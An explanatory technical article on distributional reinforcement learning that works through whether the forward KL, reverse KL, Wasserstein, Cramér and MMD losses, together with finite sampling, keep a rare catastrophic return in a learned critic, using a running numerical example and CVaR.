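# Mode-seeking and mass-covering divergences, and whether learned return distributions keep rare outcomes

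## Return distributions and what it takes to keep a rare outcome

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take in an environment. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its policy gives the probability of each available action in every state. The return is the sum of all rewards from a state onward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Because the environment and the policy can both be random, the same action in the same state can lead to a different return each time.

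Most of the field averages over this randomness. The lecture slides *Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, 2023) quote Richard Bellman, who wrote in 1957 that people fairly unanimously accepted some average of the possible outcomes as the measure of a policy. The average return is called the value, and the model that predicts the return is called the critic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses "prediction" or "policy evaluation" for estimating the expected return of a fixed policy, and "control" for finding the policy with the highest expected return.

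In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the return distribution, which gives the probability of every possible return for a given state, action and policy. (Earlier papers call it the "value distribution"; *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argued that "return distribution" is more correct.) This distribution describes chance in the world and in the policy, not ignorance about the world. For example, a critic that has learned that a bridge gives way once in a hundred crossings differs from one with too little data to tell whether the bridge is sound.

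A critic that predicts a distribution of returns can in principle represent an outcome that is both improbable and severe, but whether it does so after training is much less certain. The outcome can be lost because of the divergence that training minimizes (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), the finite sample of experience, the format in which the critic stores its prediction, the repeated updates from state to state, or the rule that turns the prediction into an action.

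### The distributional Bellman equation

Every return consists of an immediate reward and a discounted later return. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, write this relation for the random return itself rather than for its average:

$$Z(x,a) \overset{D}{=} R(x,a) + \gamma\, Z(X',A')$$

Here Z(x,a) is the random return after action a in state x, R(x,a) is the random reward, and X′ and A′ are the next state and the action the policy takes there. The D above the equals sign means the two sides have the same distribution, though individual draws may differ. The randomness on the right side comes from the reward, the next state and action, and the return from there on.

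The Bellman update applies the equation from right to left. It takes the return distribution at each possible next state, multiplies every outcome by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the resulting distributions in proportion to the probabilities of the next states.

Suppose there are two states, A and B, with one action in each, and γ is 0.9. In B the episode ends with a reward of +10 with probability 0.99 and -100 with probability 0.01. In A the agent earns a reward of 1 and moves to B. The update at A turns +10 into 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and -100 into 1 + 0.9 × (-100) = -89. The return distribution at A therefore puts probability 0.99 on 10 and 0.01 on -89. Discounting makes the bad outcome a little milder but doesn't change its probability. Mixing does change probabilities. If A led to B only half the time and otherwise ended the episode, the return of -89 would have probability 0.005.

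In practice the critic doesn't have the true distribution at B, so it builds the target for A from its own prediction for B. This is called bootstrapping, which Bellemare and colleagues describe with a phrase from Sutton and Barto's textbook, "learn a guess from a guess". Training then moves the model distribution Q, which the critic predicts, towards the target distribution P. If the critic's prediction at B has lost the -100, the one-step target at A will lack the -89, however closely the critic fits that target.

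### The running example and its CVaR

In the running example, the return at B is +10 with probability 0.99 and -100 with probability 0.01, so its mean is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (-100) = 8.9. Deleting the bad outcome would raise the mean only to 10, so a critic can miss that outcome and still have a small error in its mean.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks at the bad end of the distribution directly. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, define it as

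$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the u-quantile, the smallest value that the return stays at or below with probability at least u. In the running example the worst 1% of outcomes consists entirely of -100, so CVaR at level 0.01 is -100. The worst 10% contains the same 0.01 of probability at -100 and another 0.09 at +10, which gives

(0.01 × (-100) + 0.09 × 10) / 0.1 = -1.

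For any level α of at least 0.01, the formula is 10 - 1.1/α. This equals -100 at level 0.01, zero at level 0.11, and the mean, 8.9, at level 1. The same gamble is therefore disastrous, slightly bad or rather good, depending on how much of the distribution is averaged.

At level 0.1, the boundary of the tail cuts through the block of probability at +10, so only part of that block counts. Rockafellar and Uryasev worked out the properties of CVaR for discrete distributions like this one in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. Papers closer to finance tend to measure losses instead of returns, so the bad tail is the upper one and the levels of interest are near 1. For example, level 0.99 in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) corresponds to 0.01 here.

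### How the field arose, and why people want the tails

Researchers have long looked beyond the mean return. In *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, Jaquette (1973) ranked policies by mean return and broke ties by preferring a smaller second moment, then a larger third moment, and so on, alternating through the higher moments. This ordering is slightly risk-averse. In *Parametric Return Density Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, Morimura, Sugiyama and colleagues (2012) noted that maximising the expected return can still leave a small chance of a large loss. They derived a Bellman equation for the probability density of the return and proposed learning that density first, then computing the user's preferred risk criterion from it.

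Bellemare and colleagues popularised the approach by arguing that the return distribution deserved a central place in reinforcement learning generally. They observed that earlier work had used the distribution only for particular purposes, such as risk-aware behaviour, and supported their argument with the scores of their algorithm, C51, on Atari 2600 video games. Within months, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which scored higher still. Bellemare, Dabney and Rowland published a textbook, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, in 2023.

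The C51 agent earned those scores by learning a distribution and acting on its mean. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar setup in systems with a separate actor (the model that picks the actions), where the critic learns the distribution and the actor trains on its mean. Good scores in either case are weak evidence that the learned distribution represents a one-in-a-hundred outcome accurately, because the tail affects the agent's choice only through its small contribution to the mean.

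People who need the tail of the return distribution use it mostly for safety limits and for risk-averse control, where the agent ranks actions by CVaR or a similar measure. Bellemare's example is robot grasping, where noisy actuators and limited sensors make the return random. *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) tests planning algorithms on five tasks designed so that the action with the best mean return differs from the one with the best CVaR. In one of them, a road network, the fast routes usually give good returns but carry a small risk of an extreme penalty, such as a crash. The evaluation measures both the CVaR of the return and how often the recommended policy leads to the catastrophe.

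A safety limit rules actions out instead of ranking them. It can cap the probability that the return falls below some threshold. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) lists this probability among the uses of a learned distribution. Ávila Pires and colleagues consider a stricter limit, that the return never fall below a threshold g, and have the agent minimise the expected shortfall below g. With g = 0, the expected shortfall in the running example is 0.01 × 100 = 1, all of it from the rare outcome. If the critic drops that outcome, the estimated shortfall is zero, the same as for a policy that meets the limit.

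A designer could enlarge the penalty until an ordinary mean-maximising agent avoids the risky action, but would need to know the penalty's probability in advance, and the critic would still have to learn it. If the alternative is a safe action with a certain return of 5, the penalty in the running example must exceed 490 to bring the mean of the risky action below 5. If the true probability were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the penalty would have to exceed 4,990. Designers also seem to be bad at such calibration. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Knox and co-workers of published reward functions for autonomous driving. Under even the most risk-averse function in that review, a policy with 2,000 times the estimated crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would have been acceptable.

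### Three ways of storing a distribution

An arbitrary return distribution does not fit in a computer's memory, and Bellman updates make even simple ones grow. Bellemare notes that if an agent on a grid may end up in any of four neighbouring cells, each with m possible returns, the updated distribution can have 4m possible returns. The next update multiplies the number again. Critics therefore store return distributions in a fixed format.

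One way to represent a return distribution is to learn a probability for each value on a fixed grid, as C51 does. When an update moves an outcome between two grid values, such as to -89 on a grid with steps of 10, the algorithm has to split its probability between them.

Another is a set of K equally weighted points, called quantiles or particles, as in QR-DQN. Each point has a fixed probability of 1/K, and training moves its position. With 100 points, exactly one must be at -100 to represent the running example.

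The critic can also learn a density, for instance the centre and width of a bell curve. How well it covers the tail then depends on the shape of the density. Alternatively, it can learn a sampler, a network that turns random noise into simulated returns. Tail coverage then depends on what the sampler has learned to produce and how many draws one takes.

*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) named the grid and the equally weighted points (the quantile approach) as the main approaches used at scale. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes them as the two prominent choices. It adds that the statistical theory of the quantile approach remains underdeveloped, including how much its estimates vary from sample to sample.

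### Three tests of survival

A critic can keep a rare outcome in one sense and lose it in another, so we distinguish three tests. The test of probability is whether the critic gives the bad outcome about the right probability, the rare mass p, which is 0.01 in the running example. The test of severity is whether it puts that outcome at about the right return, here -100. The test of choice is whether an agent that relies on the critic picks the action it would have picked had it known the true distribution.

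In the test of choice, the alternative is again a safe action with a certain return of 5, and the agent chooses by CVaR at level 0.1. The risky action's true CVaR is -1, so the safe action is the right choice. The results below are for four hypothetical critics, each with a different prediction for the risky action.

| Prediction for the risky action | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | Probability | Severity | Choice |
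|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth: +10 (0.99), -100 (0.01) | 8.9 | -1 | | | safe |
| +10 (0.5), +7.8 (0.5) | 8.9 | 7.8 | wrong | wrong | risky, wrong |
| +10 (0.99), -20 (0.01) | 9.7 | 7 | right | wrong | risky, wrong |
| +10 (0.999), -100 (0.001) | 9.89 | 8.9 | wrong | right | risky, wrong |
| +10 (0.9), -1 (0.1) | 8.9 | -1 | wrong | wrong | safe, right |

The critic that predicts +10 or +7.8 with equal probability gets the mean right but the rest of the distribution wrong. Its worst predicted return is +7.8, with no probability on any loss, and it leads the agent to take a gamble that returns -100 one time in a hundred.

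The critic that predicts -1 with probability 0.1 is in some ways more troubling, because it would pass a fairly serious audit. Its mean and its CVaR at level 0.1 are exactly right, and the agent chooses correctly. But the critic has lost the -100 outcome, so its CVaR at level 0.01 is -1 when the true value is -100. If checked against this critic's predictions, the risky action would also pass a safety limit that forbids more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a return below -50.

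Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of an episode's return depends on the whole course of the episode and does not break down state by state as the mean does. Whether a gamble is acceptable late in an episode depends on what the agent has already won or lost. The usual remedy is to add a variable to the state. Ávila Pires and colleagues add a running account of past rewards, which they call stock. Without such a variable, an agent may choose badly even when its critic has learned every return distribution correctly.

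An agent that maximises the mean, however, chooses correctly with any of the four critics in the table, because the risky action has the higher mean and every critic ranks it first. The agent's average score is therefore the same with each critic. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for learned models of the environment: a model that meets the standard condition for planning optimally for the mean may not be good enough to plan optimally under a risk measure.

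## What each divergence charges for leaving out a rare outcome

A divergence is a function of two distributions that equals zero when they match and is positive otherwise. Training uses gradient descent to lower the divergence between the target distribution P and the model distribution Q. An error in Q tends to last if correcting it would lower the divergence only a little, or if the critic could correct it only by making another error that raises the divergence more.

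The penalty is easiest to calculate when Q leaves out the rare outcome completely. In the running example, P gives +10 with probability 0.99 and -100 with probability 0.01. Here, Q puts all its probability on +10. All logarithms are natural.

### Divergences that compare probabilities

The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) has two directions, because swapping P and Q changes its value:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

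KL(P||Q) is forward KL and KL(Q||P) is reverse KL. Both are sums over the possible returns x, or integrals when the distributions have densities.

In forward KL, each return x contributes one term to the sum. If P(x) is positive, the logarithm in that term grows without limit as Q(x) approaches zero, so omitting a single possible return makes the whole sum infinite, however improbable the return is. If P(x) is zero, the term is zero whatever Q(x) is, because 0 log 0 counts as 0. Giving probability to an impossible return still raises the divergence indirectly, because it leaves Q with less probability for the returns that do happen. A divergence that becomes infinite when Q gives zero probability to a return that is possible under P is called zero-avoiding, or mass-covering.

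Reverse KL has Q(x) in front of the logarithm. A return that Q leaves out contributes nothing, because Q(x) log Q(x) shrinks to zero along with Q(x). But if Q gives any probability to a return that has zero probability under P, the sum is infinite. This property is called zero-forcing, and also mode-seeking, because a Q too simple to match all of P tends to settle on one mode, or peak, of P. In the running example, reverse KL is log(1/0.99), or about 0.0101. All of it comes from the +10, to which Q gives probability 1 instead of 0.99.

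Forward KL approaches infinity slowly. If Q keeps a probability of 0.0001 on the -100, a hundredth of the true value, forward KL is

0.99 × log(0.99/0.9999) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.0001) = 0.036.

Each further tenfold cut in the critic's probability adds about 0.023 to forward KL, which would still be only about 2.25 at a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Many critics compute their probabilities with a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so their penalty for neglecting a catastrophe is finite and often modest.

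The vocabulary comes from approximate Bayesian inference, which replaces an intractable distribution with a simpler one. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, wrote of "zero-forcing" and "mode-seeking" divergences and called the opposite type "inclusive", a term he credited to Frey, Patrascu, Jaakkola and Moran (2000). Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, call the inclusive type "mass-covering" and "zero-avoiding". They also call KL(P||Q) the reverse direction, because their field usually starts from KL(Q||P), so it is worth checking the formula whenever a paper says "reverse".

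Minka placed both directions in one family, the α-divergences:

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{\sum_x \left[\alpha P(x)+(1-\alpha)Q(x)-P(x)^{\alpha}Q(x)^{1-\alpha}\right]}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

As α approaches 1 this divergence becomes forward KL, and as α approaches 0 it becomes reverse KL. If Q(x) = 0 for a return with true probability p, the term for that return is p/(1-α) for α below 1 and infinite for α at or above 1. With p = 0.01, the term is 0.005 at α = -1, 0.01 at α = 0, 0.02 at α = 0.5, 0.1 at α = 0.9 and 1 at α = 0.99. If instead P(x) = 0 and Q(x) = q, so that Q includes a return that the true distribution rules out, the term is q/α for positive α and infinite for α at or below 0. Both penalties are finite when α is between 0 and 1, and at α = 0.5 they are equal if p = q. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) numbers the same family in the opposite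 direction, with forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1.

The member at α = 0.5 is a version of the Hellinger distance. The more common squared Hellinger distance, 1 minus the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)), is a quarter of Minka's version and equals 0.005 in the running example. The member at α = 2 is half the usual chi-squared divergence, and it penalizes near-omissions much more than forward KL does. If Q assigns probability 0.0001 to the -100 return, the α = 2 divergence is 0.49 and forward KL is 0.036.

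Total variation is half the sum of |P(x) - Q(x)|. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and here it is 0.01.

All of these are f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)\right]-f(1)$$

for some convex function f. (Where Q is zero, the formula takes a limit.) The formula contains the ratio of the two probabilities at each return but not the size of the return. Dropping a -100 therefore costs exactly as much as dropping a +9 of the same probability.

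### Distances that count how far probability moves

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of probability and measures the least cost of reshaping one pile into another. For returns on a line, the cheapest plan matches the worst 1% of P with the worst 1% of Q, the next 1% with the next, and so on. If Δ(u) is the gap between the u-quantile of P and the u-quantile of Q, the Wasserstein-k distance is

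$$W_k=\Bigl(\int_0^1 \Delta(u)^k\,du\Bigr)^{1/k}$$

In the running example, the quantiles differ only over the lowest 1%, where the gap is 110. Wasserstein-1 is therefore 0.01 × 110 = 1.1. Wasserstein-2 squares the gap before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives √(0.01 × 110²) = 11.

The Cramér distance compares cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of a return at or below x:

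$$\ell_2^2(P,Q)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F_P(x)-F_Q(x)\right)^2dx$$

Between -100 and +10, the cumulative probability is 0.01 under P and 0 under Q. The Cramér distance is therefore 0.01² × 110 = 0.011.

*The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) argued for such distances on the ground that KL cannot reward a model that "gets it almost right". For example, a critic that predicts -99 instead of -100, with the right probability of 0.01, has infinite forward KL, the same as a critic that omits the catastrophe, but its Wasserstein-1 distance is only 0.01. The paper's main criticism of the Wasserstein distance is that its gradients are biased when estimated from samples.

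Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, starts from a kernel k(x,y), a function that scores the similarity of two returns. With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y)$$

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical returns and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If its width is much smaller than 110, the similarity of -100 and +10 is practically zero, and the squared MMD is 0.01² × (1 + 1 - 0) = 0.0002. Moving the catastrophe further away has practically no effect, because the similarity can't fall below zero. With the unbounded kernel -|x-y|, the squared MMD is the energy distance, which for returns on a line is twice the Cramér distance, or 0.022.

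### The price of dropping the -100

In the table, p is the probability of the rare outcome and d is the distance between the two outcomes, which is 110 in the running example. The last column is for a catastrophe ten times as far from +10, at a return of -1,090.

| Divergence | Price | Formula | Ten times further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Forward KL if Q keeps 0.0001 | 0.036 | depends on what Q keeps | 0.036 |
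| Reverse KL | 0.0101 | -log(1-p) | 0.0101 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | p | 0.01 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.005 | 1-√(1-p) | 0.005 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 1.1 | p × d | 11 |
| Wasserstein-2 | 11 | √p × d | 110 |
| Cramér | 0.011 | p² × d | 0.11 |
| Squared MMD, narrow Gaussian kernel | 0.0002 | 2p² | 0.0002 |

The penalties in different rows are not directly comparable, because multiplying a training loss by 100 makes every penalty in it 100 times larger without changing which Q is best. We can instead compare how each divergence trades one error for another. Suppose a second critic predicts the -100 perfectly but misplaces the ordinary outcome, which should be +10. Under Wasserstein-2, the ordinary outcome must be off by about 11 before the divergence penalises this error as much as dropping the catastrophe. The figure is 1.1 under Wasserstein-1, 0.011 under the Cramér distance, and 0.014 under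 squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. A critic that minimises the Cramér distance can therefore reduce its loss as much by correcting its main prediction by about 0.01 as by recovering the catastrophe.

The penalty for leaving out an outcome shrinks as the outcome becomes rarer. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty under Wasserstein-1 falls tenfold, to 0.11. Under the Cramér distance and squared MMD it falls a hundredfold, because both depend on p². Under Wasserstein-2 it falls only to about 3.5, which makes Wasserstein-2 the best of the distances in the table for keeping an extreme outcome.

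A small divergence from the true distribution doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The critic that leaves out the catastrophe has a Wasserstein-1 distance of only 1.1 from the truth, yet it leads the agent to take the gamble. The earlier critic that predicted -1 with probability 0.1 has a larger distance, 1.98, but it led the agent to the safe action.

The divergence also determines which errors a model makes when it can't match the target exactly. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues tested this with a target on the returns 0, 1 and 10 and a model that had to give 1 and 10 the same probability. Both the Wasserstein and the Cramér solutions put too little probability on 0. This matched the cumulative distribution better overall, because an error in the probability of 10 shifts that distribution over the whole gap from 1 to 10, while an error in the probability of 0 shifts it only between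 0 and 1.

The difference is plainer when the target's largest outcome is rare. Suppose the true probabilities of 0, 1 and 10 are 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. Forward KL then gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the model assigns 10 a probability 25 times the true one. Wasserstein-1 gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, which is exactly right for 10 but leaves a probability of only 0.01 for 1, an outcome that happens 49% of the time.

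### Fitting one bell curve to the example

The two directions of KL differ most clearly when Q is too simple to match P. Suppose Q is a single Gaussian, and P is the running example with each outcome given a standard deviation of 1, which makes P a mixture of a tall Gaussian at +10 and a tiny one at -100.

Minka explains that the Gaussian Q that minimizes forward KL has the same mean and variance as P. Here the mean is 8.9 and the variance is 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 110² = 120.8, so the standard deviation is about 11. The Gaussian that minimizes reverse KL is very close to N(10, 1), which fits the common outcome and leaves out the rare one.

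| | Truth | Forward KL fit | Reverse KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| Probability of a return below -90 | 0.01 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | practically 0 |
| Probability of a return below 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | practically 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | -2.6 | -10.4 | 8.2 |
| CVaR at level 0.01 | -100 | -20 | 7.3 |

Each divergence is much lower for the Gaussian that minimizes it. Forward KL is about 2.3 for the wide Gaussian and 60 for the narrow one. Reverse KL is about 0.01 for the narrow Gaussian and 58 for the wide one, because the wide Gaussian puts most of its probability on returns that are extremely improbable under P.

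A mass-covering divergence guarantees some density wherever P has some, but not the right amount. The forward fit's density at the catastrophic return of -100 is positive, but it is about 10⁻²³, where the true density is 0.004. The fit instead puts probability on moderate losses that almost never happen, and it gives a return below zero a probability of one in five when the true probability is one in a hundred. As a result, it is too pessimistic about the worst tenth of outcomes and far too optimistic about the worst hundredth. If the agent uses CVaR at level 0.1 and the alternative is a certain return of 5, the forward fit leads to the right choice and the reverse fit to the wrong one. Both fits fail the tests of probability and severity.

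Minka makes the same point with a discrete example. He takes two binary variables that are always equal and approximates their joint distribution with a model that treats them as independent. If both variables are 0 with probability 1/4, forward KL keeps the individual probabilities right, so the model gives "both are 0" a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Reverse KL gives that case probability 0. Similarly, if two safety systems always fail together, with probability 0.01, the forward KL fit gets each system's failure rate right but gives a joint failure a probability of 0.0001, which is a hundred times too low.

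Minka also tracked how a single Gaussian fit to a mixture of two Gaussians changes with α. The fit changed smoothly, and most sharply around α = 0.5. He noted that minimizing a divergence with α between 0 and 1 tends to produce a fit that represents several modes but leaves out those far from the main mass. The penalty for omitting a mode, p/(1-α), doesn't depend on its distance, but a single Gaussian can reach a distant mode only by stretching across the empty space between, which adds more to the divergence as the gap widens.

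### When the direction matters

If Q can represent P exactly and training reaches the minimum, all of these divergences give Q = P. Minka's advice follows from this. He wrote that if the family fits the target well, the choice of divergence hardly matters and one should pick whichever takes the least computation. If the fit is middling, the choice depends on what the approximation is for.

In one experiment close to the needs of a safety limit, he fitted single Gaussians to many random mixtures of two Gaussians and measured the error in the predicted probability of a value above zero. Forward KL had the smallest average error, and mode-seeking divergences did badly because they tended to put all the probability on one side. This supports forward KL for threshold probabilities in general, but it is weak evidence about rare outcomes, since a model can drop a one-in-a-hundred event from such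 a probability and be wrong by only 0.01.

The direction can also matter when Q is flexible enough, if training stops early. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, analysed this case for categorical distributions, which assign a probability to each of a fixed list of outcomes. Each outcome had its own adjustable score, or logit, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. The authors worked out what one step of gradient descent does to the log-probability of an outcome. With a learning rate η, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every outcome, the change is

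$$\text{forward KL:}\quad \eta\,\bigl(P(x)-Q(x)\bigr)$$

$$\text{reverse KL:}\quad \eta\,Q(x)\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right]$$

Under forward KL, the push on an outcome equals the difference between its true probability and its predicted probability, Q(x). Under reverse KL, the push includes Q(x) as a factor, so it almost vanishes when Q(x) is close to zero.

Reverse KL is much slower than forward KL to restore a rare outcome whose probability the critic underestimates. In the running example, suppose the critic gives the -100 a probability of 0.0001. If we leave out η, forward KL raises its logit by 0.0099 and reverse KL raises it by 0.00046, about 21 times less. If the probability has fallen to one in a million, the push under reverse KL is about a thousand times weaker than under forward KL. Reverse KL is faster when the critic overestimates the probability of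 the -100. Starting from equal probabilities of 0.5, forward KL lowers the logit of the -100 by 0.49 and reverse KL lowers it by 1.15.

Tajwar and colleagues also proved that when Q underestimates two outcomes that are equally probable under P, reverse KL may faster raise the one with the higher probability under Q. For example, if two catastrophes each have a true probability of 0.01 and a critic gives them 0.001 and 0.0001, reverse KL pushes the first up about five times harder than the second. Forward KL pushes both up almost equally, and the second slightly harder because its shortfall is larger.

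These results describe exact single steps with a separate logit for every outcome. They don't cover neural networks, where outcomes and states share parameters and a step that raises one probability can shift many others. The accompanying experiments, on small decision problems and language models, compared whole training methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the divergence. Tajwar and colleagues saw the faster movement under reverse KL as an advantage because they wanted models to concentrate probability on good responses quickly. Kruszewski and colleagues later blamed the same tendency for the loss of diversity in language models trained on verifiable rewards.

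### Which methods minimise which direction

Forward KL splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)$$

Q appears only in the second part, which with its minus sign is the cross-entropy. Averaging -log Q(x) over outcomes drawn from P estimates it. Maximum likelihood minimises this average over observed data, so it minimises forward KL, as does training any classifier with cross-entropy. Tajwar and colleagues show that weighted versions, in which better examples count for more, minimise forward KL to a reweighted target.

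Estimating reverse KL requires samples from Q and the value of P(x) at each sample. This suits Bayesian inference, where the target density is usually computable up to a constant but hard to sample from, so most variational inference minimises reverse KL. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model also minimises reverse KL, with a target distribution that depends on the reward.

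A critic, by contrast, usually has sampled returns, or targets built from its own later predictions, but no formula for the true return distribution. C51 minimises a cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising forward KL. QR-DQN uses a quantile loss related to Wasserstein-1, and other critics use the Cramér distance or MMD. Reverse KL would also be unusable in a critic like C51. When an episode ends, the target is a single return, so all its probability is on at most two grid values. The softmax gives every other grid value a positive probability, which would make reverse KL infinite.

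Common return critics do not minimise reverse KL, so mode-seeking in the KL sense does not explain why such a critic leaves out a catastrophic outcome. The cause lies instead in the sample, the format used to represent the distribution, the Bellman updates, or a penalty for the omission that was finite and too small.

In soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for continuous control, the actor's update minimises reverse KL between the policy's action distribution and a distribution that favours actions with a high predicted value. Zero-forcing in this update can make the agent abandon a good way of acting, but it doesn't directly remove a bad return from the critic's prediction.

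Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, examine the same problem in image generators. They note that a standard policy gradient weights each sampled output by how far its reward exceeds the average, regardless of how probable the output is under the policy, so dropping a mode incurs no direct penalty. Their alternative compares the policy with a reward-based target within a group of sampled outputs, and they prove that the resulting forward KL goes to infinity if the probability of any output in the group goes to zero. This guarantee covers only the group, which in their system consists of 27 samples from the policy. If the draws were independent, an outcome with probability 0.01 would be missing from 76% of such groups, and one whose probability had already fallen close to zero would almost never appear.

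### Covering mass with stable estimates

A larger α penalizes omissions more, but Wang and colleagues explain why raising it tends to fail in variational inference. The usual estimate of an α-divergence draws outcomes from Q and averages the ratio P(x)/Q(x) raised to the power α. If Q gives the -100 a probability of 0.0001, the ratio there is 100. At α = 2, that outcome enters the average with a weight of 10,000 but is drawn only once in ten thousand samples on average. Most estimates therefore miss it, and the few that include it are enormous.

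With continuous distributions, the average may be infinite. Suppose P and Q are Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 2 and 1, respectively. By a formula in the paper, powers of the ratio P/Q have a finite average under Q only when the exponent is below 4/3, so the divergence at α = 2 is infinite. Even at α = 1, the estimate has infinite variance, because the variance involves the square of the ratio.

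The tail-adaptive f-divergence limits the influence of very large ratios by using each ratio's rank instead of its size. The algorithm draws a batch of outcomes from Q, computes the ratio for each, and finds what fraction of the batch has a ratio at least as large. It weights each outcome's gradient by that fraction raised to a negative power β. With β = -1 and a batch of 100, the outcome with the largest ratio gets a weight of 100, the next gets 50, the next 33, and so on. After normalisation, the largest weight is about 19% of the total, whether the outcome's ratio is ten or ten million. Outcomes that Q underestimates still count for more than others, but no single one can dominate the update.

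The method's guarantee is weaker than its motivation suggests. Wang and colleagues prove that the weight has a finite average for any β above -1, and applying the same result to the squared weight shows that the variance is finite only for β above -0.5. However, they found that β = -1 almost always worked best in practice. At that value, neither the average nor the variance is guaranteed to be finite for an unlimited population, although the weights in any finite batch remain bounded.

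In their 2018 experiments, the method recovered the modes of ten-component Gaussian mixtures better than fixed α-divergences in ten dimensions, and about equally well in two. It also earned higher final rewards than the original soft actor-critic on simulated robot control tasks. In those tasks it replaced the reverse KL in the policy update but didn't change the critic's loss, so the gains don't show whether it would improve predicted returns. Kruszewski and colleagues had the same instability in 2025 when they moved towards forward KL, and they handled it by capping the ratio at a fixed maximum.

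Ranking and capping both limit the weight of a drawn outcome, but neither helps with an outcome missing from the sample. If Q gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.0001, a batch of 100 draws has about a 1% chance of containing it. Both methods also need the value of P at each drawn outcome, which a critic learning from experience doesn't have.

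## Learning rare outcomes from samples

Training compares the model distribution Q with a finite number of returns drawn from the target distribution P, so it penalizes Q for leaving out an outcome only if that outcome was sampled. If every sampled return is +10, a Q that puts all its probability on +10 has zero divergence relative to the sample, even under forward KL.

In the running example, 100 independent samples have about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing the -100 outcome, a 37% chance of containing it exactly once, and a 26% chance of containing it more than once. A critic that copies the sample will therefore assign that outcome a probability of 0, 0.01, or at least 0.02, respectively. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 299 samples, or 2,995 if its true probability is 0.001. These counts are for a single state and action. A neural network can also learn from similar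 states, but this helps only if their rare outcomes are similar too.

### Why a Wasserstein loss can erase a rare outcome

Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small batch of samples. A loss has unbiased sample gradients if the gradient from a batch, averaged over all possible batches, equals the gradient of the true loss. Bellemare and colleagues proved in their 2017 paper on the Cramér distance that the Wasserstein distance lacks this property.

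Their proof uses a distribution with only two outcomes, so it applies directly to the running example. Let p̂ be the fraction of -100s in a batch of m samples, and let q be the probability that the critic gives to -100. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the batch and the critic is 110 × |p̂ - q|. Its gradient with respect to q is +110 when q is above p̂ and -110 when q is below it, however large the gap. Averaged over batches, the gradient is

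$$110\,\bigl(2\Pr(\hat p<q)-1\bigr)$$

Training moves q to the median of p̂, where half the batches have a lower frequency and half a higher one. The true loss, 110 × |p - q|, is smallest at p, the mean of p̂. For a rare outcome, the median and mean can be far apart. If more than half of all batches contain no catastrophe, the median is zero, and training drives q to zero. A batch of 68 samples misses the -100 outcome with probability 0.505, and a batch of 69 misses it with probability 0.4998. With batches of 68 samples or fewer, the critic therefore learns to give the catastrophe zero probability, even though it keeps appearing in the data at the right rate.

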